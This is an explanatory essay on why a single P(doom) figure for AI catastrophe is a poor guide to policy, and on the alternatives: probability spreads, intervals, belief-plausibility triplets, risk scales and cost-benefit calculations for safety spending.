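The chance of drawing a heart from a shuffled pack of cards is 25%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the concerned participants initially gave the same probability to an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The card figure comes from counting the hearts in the pack, and further thought won't improve it, whereas the AI figure depends on disputed arguments about machines that don't exist yet. A minister who hears only the two percentages won't know about this difference.

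People have proposed several alternatives to a single number. A forecaster could describe how her credence is spread over possible values of the risk, give an interval without favouring any value inside it, or report the evidence for catastrophe separately from the evidence against it.

### A spread of possible risks

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the health economist Alex Bates argues that people who quote a single P(doom) overlook how lopsided their uncertainty is. Bates surveyed 42 readers of forums that discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Respondents estimated six conditional probabilities adapted from Joseph Carlsmith's premises, such as the chance that a misaligned AI would gain enough power to disempower nearly everyone. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance that, if somebody builds AGI, out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe.

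Bates then had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiply the six answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. Just over half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Bates's best single estimate was about 1.6%.

The results bunch together at the low end because a very high answer can't make up for a very low one. Six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%. If one of them falls to 10%, the product drops to 0.8%, and raising another to 100% only raises it to 1.3%.

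This also makes the mean differ from the median. Suppose there are only two steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%, independently of the other. The risk is then 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, all equally likely. The median is 9%, but the mean is 25%, because 81% is much larger than the rest. Someone who accepts this spread should have a 25% credence in doom, by the same averaging that Ord and colleagues use for arguments that may be flawed.

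The mean of Bates's 5,000 results was about 9.6%. The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, found by converting each result to odds, multiplying them together, taking the 5,000th root and converting back to a probability. Some forecasters like this method for combining different people's forecasts, but it gives tiny values a lot of influence. The 1.6% isn't the credence of somebody who thinks the 5,000 results are equally likely to be right. Bates accepts that people could dispute whether it represents fair betting odds, and would rather they looked at the whole spread.

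If the steps are independent, uncertainty about them doesn't lower the mean, because the mean of the products equals the product of the means. The 18.7% was higher than 9.6% only because Bates had used geometric means of odds for the six steps. Mixing answers from different people also hides that someone who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the others. When Bates multiplied each person's own six answers, the mean was about 17%.

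For a single choice by expected value, only the mean risk matters. Suppose doom would destroy all of the future's value, and a treaty would remove the risk but sacrifice 10% of that value. One official knows that the risk is 25%, so she expects the treaty to gain 25 − 10 = 15%. Another thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. For him, the treaty loses 9% in the first case and gains 39% in the second, which also averages 15%. If he used the geometric mean of the odds, which gives a risk of about 9%, he would wrongly reject the treaty.

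The spread matters if he can learn more before choosing. If research could tell him which risk is the true one, he would sign only if the risk was 49%, and his expected gain would rise from 15% to 19.5% of the future's value. The research is worth up to 4.5% of the future's value to him, and nothing to the first official. Bates's best point is that this kind of knowledge is valuable, because a government might give up much of the economic benefit of AI to reduce a high risk, which would be a waste if the risk was low. Bates wants funders to put far more money into finding out which is true, and thinks the most informative question is whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over.

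The spread also determines how fast an estimate should change. Suppose both officials are estimating the risk per decade. After a decade without a catastrophe, the first should still estimate a 25% risk for the next one, but the second should lower their estimate to about 17%, since survival is evidence for the lower risk.

### When a far-fetched model sets the answer

Averaging can give a lot of influence to a model that the forecaster hardly believes. For example, *The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox* (titotal, 2024) describes a forecaster with 5% credence in a model where doom is almost certain, 70% in one where it has a 1% chance, and 25% in one where it has a one-in-a-trillion chance. Averaging gives her a P(doom) of 5.7%, of which 5 percentage points come from a model she thinks is 95% likely to be wrong.

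In the example that gives the post its title, a journalist asks a cosmologist how likely it is that our world is a simulation and that whoever runs it will shut it down. He has no idea, but when she presses him, he says the probability is above 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and assigns 1% credence to each of the hundred orders of magnitude between that and 1. His median is 10⁻⁵⁰, but his mean is about 1 in 230. A few days later, a newspaper headline attributes that figure to a "renowned cosmologist". Suppose he could press a button that would make a shutdown impossible but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the universe. By expected value he should press it, but titotal thinks that would be crazy.

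The journalist's sum is correct, but the cosmologist has assumed more than his answer suggests. About nine-tenths of the 1 in 230 comes from his 1% credence that the risk is at least 10%, and his only reason for that 1% is that he stopped his range at 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If he had spread his credence evenly down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the mean would have been about 1 in 2,300.

Using the median instead would cause worse mistakes. Someone who thinks it 40% likely that her building is on fire has a median estimate of the danger close to zero, and she should still leave. It makes more sense to examine the model that contributes most of the number. The official who receives the 5.7% should ask why the first model deserves a weight of 5% and not 0.5%, since the lower weight would reduce the total to about 1.2%. She can't ask that if she sees only the 5.7%.

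### Intervals

A spread needs a weight for every possible value, and someone with very little evidence may have no basis for the weights. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Credences of 18%, 54% and 91% that the next object will be toothpaste all seem arbitrary, and a faster computer wouldn't help. By contrast, if a biased coin has landed heads in 83% of thousands of tosses, your credence in heads should clearly be close to 83%. Many philosophers conclude that in cases like the bag, your credence should be imprecise, such as an interval from 10% to 80% with no value inside it that represents your view better than the others.

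Elga argues that this permits foolish choices. Let H be a claim for which you have that interval, and suppose you know that somebody is about to offer you two bets, one straight after the other:

- Bet A costs you $10 if H is true and pays you $15 if it is false.
- Bet B pays you $15 if H is true and costs you $10 if it is false.

If you take both bets, you gain $5 whatever happens. Bet A is favourable if the probability of H is below 60%, and bet B if it is above 40%. Every probability is below 60% or above 40%, so anyone with a precise credence will take at least one bet. Your interval extends below 40% and above 60%, so the natural rule for intervals makes each bet optional. You may therefore refuse both and give up a guaranteed $5.

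One way to avoid this is to bet as if your credence were the midpoint of the interval, 45%. A ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then be worth exactly $45 to you. Elga objects that evidence too vague to support a credence of exactly 45% is also too vague to support a price of exactly $45.

Chandler replies in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga has refuted only the more permissive rules for choosing with intervals. Elga's argument also evaluates bet A as if you didn't know that bet B was coming. If you compare whole plans, taking both bets is worth $5 at every probability in your interval, while refusing both is worth nothing, so you have no reason to refuse both. A cautious person who judges each plan by its lowest expected value would take both, because bet A alone could have an expected loss of $5 and bet B alone could have an expected loss of $7.50. Bradley and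 Steele also conclude in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of choices, and that Elga's assumptions are too strong.

A drawback of this reply is that it can make what you should do now depend on what you did earlier. Suppose you refuse bet A, perhaps by mistake, and now have to decide about bet B. You have learned nothing about H, and bet B would be optional if it were the only bet. But because you refused bet A, you have to take bet B to avoid the foolish combination. Someone with a precise credence never has to take a bet for that kind of reason. But people often stick to plans because of what they have already done, so this seems a weak reason to make up a number.

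An official can use an interval to tell which choices the evidence settles. If she puts the risk from AI between 1% and 50%, a treaty that removes the risk but lowers the future's value by 0.5% is worth signing at every point in the interval. If the treaty lowers that value by 10%, it is worth signing at 50% but not at 1%, and she has to decide on other grounds or look for more evidence.

A wide enough interval gives almost no guidance about which action to choose. Some people argue on this basis that altruists have no impartial reason to prefer one action to another. In July 2026 Vasco Grilo dismissed that argument in a forum post also called *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, because he agrees with Elga that credences should be precise.

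### Belief and plausibility

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, recommends measuring ignorance separately. Suppose you are about to roll a six-sided die and have seen only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. Lohn distinguishes three questions:

- How confident can you be that it will land on a star? You know of only one star, so the answer is 1/6. Lohn calls this belief.
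- How plausible is a star? You can rule out only the two blank faces, so the answer is 4/6. This is plausibility.
- How probable is a star? One of the three faces you have seen has a star, so 1/3 is a reasonable estimate.

Lohn writes such evidence as a triplet [C, N, I]. C is certainty that the catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1. Belief is C, and plausibility is C + I, or everything except N. In the die example, where a star stands for the catastrophe, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

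In this system, a lack of evidence for something doesn't count as evidence against it. If an 80% reliable witness accuses a man of murder, your belief that the man is guilty is 0.8. The other 0.2 is ignorance, because an unreliable witness may still have named the right person.

Lohn shows that the sceptics and the concerned group from the 2023 study could have had the same belief in catastrophe. The triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gives the sceptics' 0.1%, and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gives the concerned group's 25%. People with those triplets would agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. Lohn infers from the two groups' arguments that their beliefs did differ, but nobody asked them the questions that would settle it.

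#### Combining two experts

If two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident that there will be a catastrophe, the result of combining their views depends on how they assign the remaining 85% and 80%.

If the rest is all ignorance, neither has evidence against catastrophe. Their combined belief in catastrophe is then 1 minus the product of their two ignorance values, or 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.32.

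If the experts put all their remaining weight on no catastrophe, they partly contradict each other. They agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, which leaves 0.29 for conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up what remains, so belief in catastrophe is 0.03/0.71 = 0.042. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so belief in catastrophe stays at 0.03.

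Lohn also considers an analyst who trusts each expert only 30%, which reduces their certainty in both directions and turns the rest into ignorance.

| What the rest of each expert's view means | Rule for conflict | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |
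| Certainty of no catastrophe, but experts only 30% reliable | Dempster's | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but experts only 30% reliable | Yager's | 0.076 | 0.59 |

The same two percentages can therefore give a belief anywhere from 3% to 32%, and the gap grows as more experts join. If ten independent experts all say 15% and assign the other 85% to ignorance, Dempster's rule gives a combined belief of 80%. If they assign that 85% to no catastrophe, the rule gives about 1 in 34 million.

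The second result is so low because, without ignorance, Dempster's rule works like Bayes' theorem with a starting credence of 50%. An expert's estimate of 15% therefore counts as evidence against catastrophe, although it would be strong evidence for catastrophe if the starting credence were 1%. Someone who started at 1% and treated the first two experts as independent would end up at 81%, not 4.2%.

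AI experts mostly read the same papers, so they are far from independent. For people who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which works much like an average. The combined belief of the two experts who are each 30% reliable is then 0.052, between their separate beliefs of 0.045 and 0.06.

#### Getting back to one probability

To turn a triplet into a probability, Lohn leaves out the ignorance and calculates C/(C + N). For the die this gives 1/3. It gives 25% both for [0.25, 0.75, 0], which describes an expert who knows everything relevant, and for [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which describes one who knows almost nothing. Lohn uses this as the main illustration of how much information a single number can leave out.

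But the second 25% depends on the formula. If we split the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe, the probability is 0.001 + 0.498, or about 50%. Lohn says in a footnote that ignorance is effectively a starting credence of 50%, but combining that credence with the second triplet by Dempster's rule also gives about 50%. We get 25% only if we assume that the missing evidence would divide in the same proportions as the evidence we have. That assumption may be reasonable for the hidden faces of a die, but it is much less reasonable when we have only 0.4% of the evidence.

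The formula gives even stranger results when there is no evidence on one side. An expert with the triplet [0.15, 0, 0.85] is 15% certain of catastrophe and ignorant about the rest, yet the formula puts her probability of catastrophe at 100%.

None of this affects the triplets themselves, which show a difference between the two experts whether or not their probabilities match. The second expert's plausibility is 0.997, and Lohn suggests that such alarming numbers could motivate more aggressive policy. But anything nobody has evidence against is almost completely plausible in this sense, including the shutdown of the cosmologist's simulation. A government can conclude from a high plausibility that it hasn't ruled a danger out, but not that the danger deserves money more than other dangers do.

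Lohn admits that the methods of combining evidence can give "strange and varied" results, and that none is always best. Suppose one expert is 99% certain that AI will go well, another is 99% certain that it will kill everyone, and each gives the remaining 1% to an AI takeover that spares people. Combining their views with Dempster's rule discards everything they disagree about and makes the takeover 100% certain.

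Lohn also warns, citing the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of the approach, that belief and plausibility aren't always lower and upper limits on the probability. In the second row of the table, for example, both are 4.2%, although neither expert would put the probability below 15%. Pearl does accept that they "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". Lohn, whose main aim is clearer communication, adds that people may estimate belief and plausibility less accurately than probabilities because they have had less practice.

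His practical advice doesn't depend on any of the formulas. He wants policymakers to keep asking experts for a probability, but also to ask separately how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and against it. An official who hears that both are weak knows that research could change the answer a lot.

### Grading a risk by the action it calls for

*Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2017) sorts risks into six colour-coded categories instead of giving precise estimates. The categories are based mostly on the probability of human extinction in the next hundred years, and each is matched to a level of action.

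| Colour | Probability in 100 years | Action | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | below 0.00001% | none | the sun becomes a red giant |
| Green | 0.00001–0.001% | minor tax incentives | asteroid impact |
| Yellow | 0.001–0.1% | major programmes, such as a carbon tax | supervolcano |
| Orange | 0.1–10% | projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project | full-scale nuclear war |
| Red | 10–100% | rationing and strict regulation | AI that nobody can control |
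| Purple | imminent | war footing | a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962 |

They call the sun's expansion "practically guaranteed" but colour it white, because it is so far in the future that nobody needs to do anything about it. Heat death would be white for the same reason. Both would rank near the top of a list of P(doom) figures without dates.

The bands are wide because people would do much the same about an asteroid with a 5% chance of hitting the Earth as about one with a 25% chance. That is sensible, although the scale puts the first in orange and the second in red. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% in the 2022 tournament are both orange, so a government using the scale wouldn't need to know which group was right. But Ord's 1 in 10 for AI falls exactly on the line between orange, which calls for a Manhattan Project, and red, which calls for rationing.

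Turchin and Denkenberger rate AI red, and say that experts could agree on that colour even if they can't estimate the probability. The colour would then be as opaque as a percentage, because an official couldn't tell whether it stood for a calculation or a shared worry. She could learn from it how large a response the experts think the danger deserves, but not whether rationing or any other measure she could order would make the catastrophe less likely.

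## When an estimate helps someone decide

An official choosing between policies needs to know how much each one would change the probability of catastrophe. P(doom) is only an upper limit on how much any policy could reduce it, since the probability can't fall below zero. Suppose two asteroids are each 90% likely to hit the Earth if nobody acts. If a rocket could push aside the first but not the second, it makes sense to launch one only at the first, even though both are equally likely to hit.

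### A policy that costs $100 billion

Suppose a government is considering a safety programme that costs $100 billion, and it values the life of each of the 8.3 billion people alive at $1 million. Extinction would then cost $8.3 quadrillion, even with no weight on future generations. If Δ (delta) is the amount by which the programme lowers the probability of extinction, the programme is worth its cost when

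Δ × $8.3 quadrillion > $100 billion

so Δ has to be more than about 0.0012 percentage points, or 1 in 83,000. The heat death drops out of any such calculation, since no policy changes its probability.

Suppose one adviser puts the risk at 2% and another at 17%. The programme is worth its cost if it removes more than about one part in 1,700 of the risk by the first estimate, or one part in 14,000 by the second. If both advisers think it would remove a hundredth of the risk, they should both support it, and the government doesn't need to find out whose estimate is better. A third adviser, who puts the risk at one in a million, should oppose it, because even removing all of that risk would save only 8,300 lives in expectation, worth $8.3 billion, which is less than the programme costs.

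The programme could also make things worse, though all three advisers assume it can't. Suppose it pays for a careful government laboratory, which might make private companies hurry to compete. If there is a 60% chance that the programme lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 40% chance that it raises it by 0.2, the expected result is an increase of 0.02 points. At $1 million a life, that is a loss of about $1.7 trillion on top of the programme's cost. If the chance of success were 80%, the expected result would be a reduction of 0.04 points, and the programme would be worth far more than it cost. Even an official who knew that P(doom) was exactly 10% would still need to estimate how the programme would change it before deciding whether to sign.

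### A small risk to everyone alive

Physicists faced a decision of this kind around the year 2000, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start a new particle accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. Some people feared it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the matter around it until it consumed the Earth. There were good theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Two groups of physicists also argued against it from observation, since cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, yet the Moon is still there and stars aren't turning into strange matter at any noticeable rate. One group calculated that the chance of disaster over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million, and called this limit "safe and stringent".

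Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied that limit by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. The other group's most cautious limit, 1 in 100,000, allowed 60,000. These are upper limits, and the true risk may well have been zero. But if a limit is the only reassurance we have, Kent thinks we should ask whether we would go ahead if the risk were that high. Nobody would have allowed the laboratory to run an experiment certain to kill 120 members of the public. A probability of 1.6 in 10 billion gives one expected death, so the probability had to be far lower than that for the expected number of deaths to be negligible.

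Regulators already limit small risks of death, although the leader of a safety panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Kent cites British rules on radioactive waste, which don't accept a yearly risk above about one in a million of killing around five people. Applied to six billion people, the same standard would require a yearly risk below about 1 in 10¹⁵. The physicists behind the first limit also made a mistake about cumulative risk. They wrote that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years, which is 50 million ten-year runs. At a risk of 2 in 100 million per run, the Earth would have about a 63% chance of being destroyed in that time.

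Kent partly accepts the objection that this ignores the benefits of physics, which might include a discovery that saves many lives. But the laboratory would then have to argue that the benefits justified the risk, not that the risk was negligible. Kent has less sympathy for the "asteroid test", which accepts any artificial risk of extinction that is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. Nobody would excuse an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year on the grounds that far more people die of natural causes.

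The judge Richard Posner tried to add up the collider's costs and benefits. As *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts, he valued a life at $50,000, multiplied by six billion, and doubled the result as a crude allowance for future people. This put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion. He arrived at a net loss of $100 million and suggested the experiment might not be worth running. *The Black Hole Case* criticises the analysis as fragile, and the price of a life is one reason. US agencies now use about $10 million, 200 times as much. In the $100 billion example, Posner's price would raise the required risk reduction to about 1 in 4,000, and the agencies' price would lower it to 1 in 830,000.

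### What governments should spend

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* applies the methods the US government uses for road safety to events that would kill at least five billion people. It starts from Ord's estimates for the next century of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these come to about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

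They propose a set of programmes that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect these to cut the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe would kill at least five out of every nine people, so the expected number of American lives saved is

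0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million ≈ 183,000

which they round down to 181,500. At $7 million a life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, this is worth $1.27 trillion. To be cautious, they suppose that the government pays at once and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost.

The result depends on the 0.1 figure, which is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a very large number of worlds that fit our present evidence, and claiming that the programmes would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Their best guess is five in a thousand. The programmes break even if they prevent a catastrophe in about one in 1,600 worlds, which is a thirtieth of the 1.85% risk. If the risk were only 0.1% per decade, they would have to remove more than 60% of it to break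 even, and few people would believe they could.

Pandemic programmes account for about 94% of the costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise, and AI gets at most $10 billion, so the total can't show that spending on AI is worthwhile. Taken alone, and on the same assumptions, the $10 billion for AI is worth spending if it reduces the risk by more than about 1 in 65,000. We can justify the pandemic programmes without an estimate of extinction risk. Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad happen about once a century. Reducing their yearly probability from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the programmes cost.

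Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave future generations out of the calculation. If a government counted every life that extinction would prevent, it would have to make extreme sacrifices for minuscule reductions in risk. It might build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, or pay scientists large salaries not to work on slightly dangerous technologies, and it would cut pensions and medical care to fund this. Shulman and Thornley think voters would soon vote such a government out.

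In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones also counts only people alive today, and gets much larger sums. He points out that at $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the roughly $85,000 per person that the US economy produces in a year. The right amount to spend depends on how far it would reduce the risk. In his baseline, a 1% risk arrives in ten years, unlimited spending could remove half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

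| Assumption that differs from the baseline | Best yearly spending |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% of GDP |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 0.1% | 0 |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |

In Jones's model, the size of the risk and the share of it that people can remove affect how much to spend only through their product. A 1% risk that can be cut by half justifies the same spending as a 10% risk that can be cut by one-twentieth. People can therefore agree on a budget even when their P(doom) estimates differ by a factor of ten, or disagree despite sharing an estimate because they differ on how much of the risk can be removed.

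Jones also ran ten million simulations in which he varied the assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, generally because the risk was very small or hard to reduce. The average therefore doesn't help a finance minister much in choosing between spending nothing and spending twice the defence budget. Gilson (2026) quotes Jones as conceding that he can't say exactly what the right number is.

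### When stopping would remove the whole risk

The level of risk matters most when the choice is whether to build the dangerous thing at all, because not building it removes the entire risk. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. Let g be the growth rate, δ the yearly probability of extinction, and v the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. In the United States v is about 6. Another year of using the AI is worthwhile as long as

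δ × v < g

If δ is 1%, the left side is 6%, which is less than 10%, so people should use the AI. If δ is 2%, the left side is 12%, so they should switch the AI off immediately. Jones says he made up both values of δ, but few people could claim to know which is closer to the truth.

If people use the AI, they get richer and have more to lose, so v rises until it reaches 10 and they should stop. How long this takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, v reaches 10 when people are 55 times as rich as today. That takes 40 years of 10% growth, with a one in three chance of extinction over that time. If the benefit shrinks faster, as many economists assume, they should stop after four and a half years, with a cumulative risk of 4%.

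In a second model, people face the whole risk once, when they adopt the AI. On the more cautious assumption about consumption, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9% in exchange for 10% growth. Unlimited wealth raises this only to 7.1%, because money can add only so much to a life. But if the AI also doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, they should accept 29%, since extra years of life don't lose their value in the same way.

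So a P(doom) of 10% for adopting the AI could be a reason to stop or to go ahead, depending on whether one expects the AI to cure diseases. The real choice is also less stark than Jones's because, as he notes, it may be better to wait while research makes the AI safer. People might then get most of the cures at a fraction of the risk, but some people alive today would die before the cures arrived.

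### Reasons that other people can check

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think governments should use such numbers for AI at all. They published *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in 2024 and republished it in October 2026. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they can check. It shouldn't act on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.
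2. There are three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: past cases, a theory from which the number follows, or the judgement of a forecaster with a good record.
3. Extinction from AI has no comparable past cases and no adequate theory, and nobody has a record of forecasting anything like it.
4. The estimates therefore can't justify restrictions on AI, such as limits on the open release of models.
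5. Governments should instead choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

The third premise is mostly right. We can't yet tell from forecasters' records whose P(doom) to trust. People have used theory to predict how much computing a human-level AI will need, by assuming it needs about as much as a brain. Even if that is correct, we can't infer from it whether anyone would lose control of the AI.

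The first premise is harder to apply than it looks, because a government can also impose risk on people by doing nothing. If it lets companies build superintelligence, everyone bears the risk, including people who reasonably reject the companies' view that the risk is acceptable. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a good rule for people who endanger only themselves, but it is less convincing when bystanders are at risk. Few people would say the public had to prove the Brookhaven collider dangerous before the laboratory had to show it was safe.

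A reader commenting on the essay objected that the uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. That is also an estimate, and if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they know whether a restriction would raise or lower it. They promised to defend the claim in a later essay.

An official who avoids numbers, calls the risk "negligible" and declines to act has still treated it as smaller than some threshold, but nobody can tell what that threshold is. Narayanan and Kapoor give a rare clue to theirs when they remark that Lina Khan's 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimist. That puts their limit for optimism at about 0.015%, though this isn't their estimate of the risk. Even if the risk were that low, the $100 billion programme would pay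 for itself if it removed a twelfth of it, so a government could still have reason to act.

Their fifth premise describes some good policies. The pandemic programmes would be worth their cost even if no pandemic could ever cause extinction. But as a general rule it would exclude any policy that only reduces the risk, however cheap, because such a policy wastes money if the risk is negligible. People buy fire insurance even though it is a waste of money in nearly every year. The same reader suggested that policies should also be helpful if the risk is high, and a government can compare the two possible mistakes. Funding the $100 billion programme loses $100 billion if the risk is negligible, while refusing to fund it loses about $1.7 trillion if the risk is 2% and the programme would have removed a hundredth of it.

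Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for drastic measures. Suppose a worldwide halt to AI development would cost $100 trillion, a little less than the world economy produces in a year. If a life is valued at $1 million, the halt would have to cut the risk by at least 1.2 percentage points to justify its cost. That is possible if the risk is 3%, the AI experts' median in the 2022 tournament, but not if it is 0.38%, the superforecasters' median. Both groups could support the $100 billion programme, but to decide on the halt, a government would need to know which group was closer to the truth. The estimates are therefore least useful for the measures that restrict people most, which are the ones that worry Narayanan and Kapoor.

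### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Narayanan and Kapoor also compare the use of expected value here to Pascal's wager. The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that it is rational to believe in God if there is any chance that he exists, because an eternity in heaven or hell outweighs everything else. If extinction is bad enough, the same reasoning makes preventing it everybody's top priority, however unlikely it is.

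*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) treats permanent harm as infinite, so any probability of ruin above zero outweighs every possible gain, and weighing harms against benefits no longer makes sense. But if we take this literally, we can't prefer a one in a trillion chance of ruin to an even chance, since both expected losses are infinite. Nearly everything a government does has some tiny chance of leading to ruin, and so does doing nothing. A ban on modified crops, for example, might cause a famine that starts a nuclear war. When every option carries such a chance, the rule forbids them all and can't help the government choose.

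Very large finite numbers cause a milder version of the problem. If we add Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives at $1 million each, the $100 billion programme is worth its cost as long as it reduces the risk by 1 in 100 billion. Nobody could tell whether a programme had an effect that small or slightly increased the risk. Thorstad's result greatly weakens arguments from such numbers, since humanity can expect far fewer than 10¹⁶ future lives if the hazard stays high. A government can also count only its living citizens, as Shulman and Thornley do. This limits how much it can lose, and a risk of one in a million then can't justify the $100 billion programme.

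A small probability can be a good reason to act. About 41,000 Americans die on the roads each year, so the average American's chance of dying there on any given day is about 1 in 3 million. Wearing a seat belt is still sensible, because we have records of what seat belts do. A tiny probability is a poor guide to action when no such evidence supports it and the action is about as likely to have the opposite effect.

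A P(doom) of 10% isn't tiny, but someone who holds that estimate may still be relying on a tiny probability when she claims that her own work will prevent doom.

### Forecasts that depend on what people do

People often arrive at a P(doom) partly by guessing what everyone else will do about the danger. Suppose a minister thinks the risk is 20% if countries race to build superintelligence and 4% if they slow down and test it carefully. She is 75% sure that they will slow down, so her P(doom) is

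0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 4% = 8%

Her colleagues hear 8%, decide that the danger is too small to justify slowing down, and join the race, which raises the risk to 20%. The minister's 8% was a fair summary of what she expected, but to choose between racing and slowing down, her colleagues needed to know that the risk was 20% if they raced and 4% if they slowed down.

A high figure can mislead in the opposite way. Someone who says 90% because she expects governments to do nothing may sound as if she thinks nothing would help. A president who says that rival countries will never slow down may convince them that he doesn't intend to either, and so make his forecast come true.

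An official can compare the risk from AI if the government passes a particular law with the risk if it doesn't, without knowing what the risk would be in a world without precautions. Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay therefore goes too far in concluding that probabilities are entirely useless here. The commenter starts with a large asteroid on its way to the Earth. People would try to deflect it and might well succeed, which lowers the probability that it will kill us, but they would still need to deflect it. The sensible approach, on this argument, is to estimate the risk without any human action. This doesn't work for AI, because without human action there would be no AI. Even a company that cares nothing for safety tries to make its products do what customers want, so there is no natural baseline without precautions.

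You can assign a probability to something you control, though some people disagree. A woman who has decided to keep her house can reasonably put the chance of selling it this year at 1%, but she can't use that estimate to decide whether to sell.

The usual reply is that hardly anybody controls what happens with AI. One defender of P(doom) guessed that the probability would differ by less than 0.01 percentage points between his best and worst possible choices, so it makes no practical difference which choice his estimate assumes. He is right about the forecast, since 10% and 10.01% are the same for nearly every purpose. But for a risk to 8.3 billion people, 0.01 percentage points is 830,000 lives in expectation. Even a ten-thousandth of that difference would be 83 lives, more than most people ever get the chance to save.

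Others answer that people who think alike tend to act alike, so each of them is in effect deciding for a group, as voters do. Critics doubt that people's choices are linked that closely. The figure of 83 lives doesn't depend on who is right. The original excuse also doesn't work for the head of a leading AI company or a large government, who may be able to change the risk by whole percentage points. She should never quote a single P(doom) as though her own choices didn't affect it.

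### What the bare number is still good for

Liron Shapira, who hosts the online show *Doom Debates* and asks his guests for their P(doom), accepts much of the criticism. He thinks arguing over whether the right answer is 30% or 70% would waste time. But more than a third of his guests don't give an answer between 10% and 90%. Some dispute the idea of probability, and others give a figure such as 0.1%. He estimates that the question yields about one bit of useful information, which is the amount you learn from a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a third of guests fall outside the range, learning whether a guest is inside or outside it gives 0.92 bits.

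Shapira's best example is a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark, whose P(doom) was above 90%, and the policy analyst Dean Ball, whose figure was below 0.1%. He found that their disagreement over policy made much more sense once they had given these numbers.

That is plausible for a drastic policy. Ball, who puts the risk at 0.1% at most, could not support the $100 trillion halt even if it were sure to work. But P(doom) explains less of the disagreement about cheap measures. At 0.1%, the $100 billion programme is worth its cost if it removes about an eightieth of the risk, so if Ball and Tegmark disagreed about it, the reason would have to be something other than their P(doom). Asking for someone's P(doom) is a useful way to start, provided that somebody then asks what would lower it.

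### Thresholds and grades

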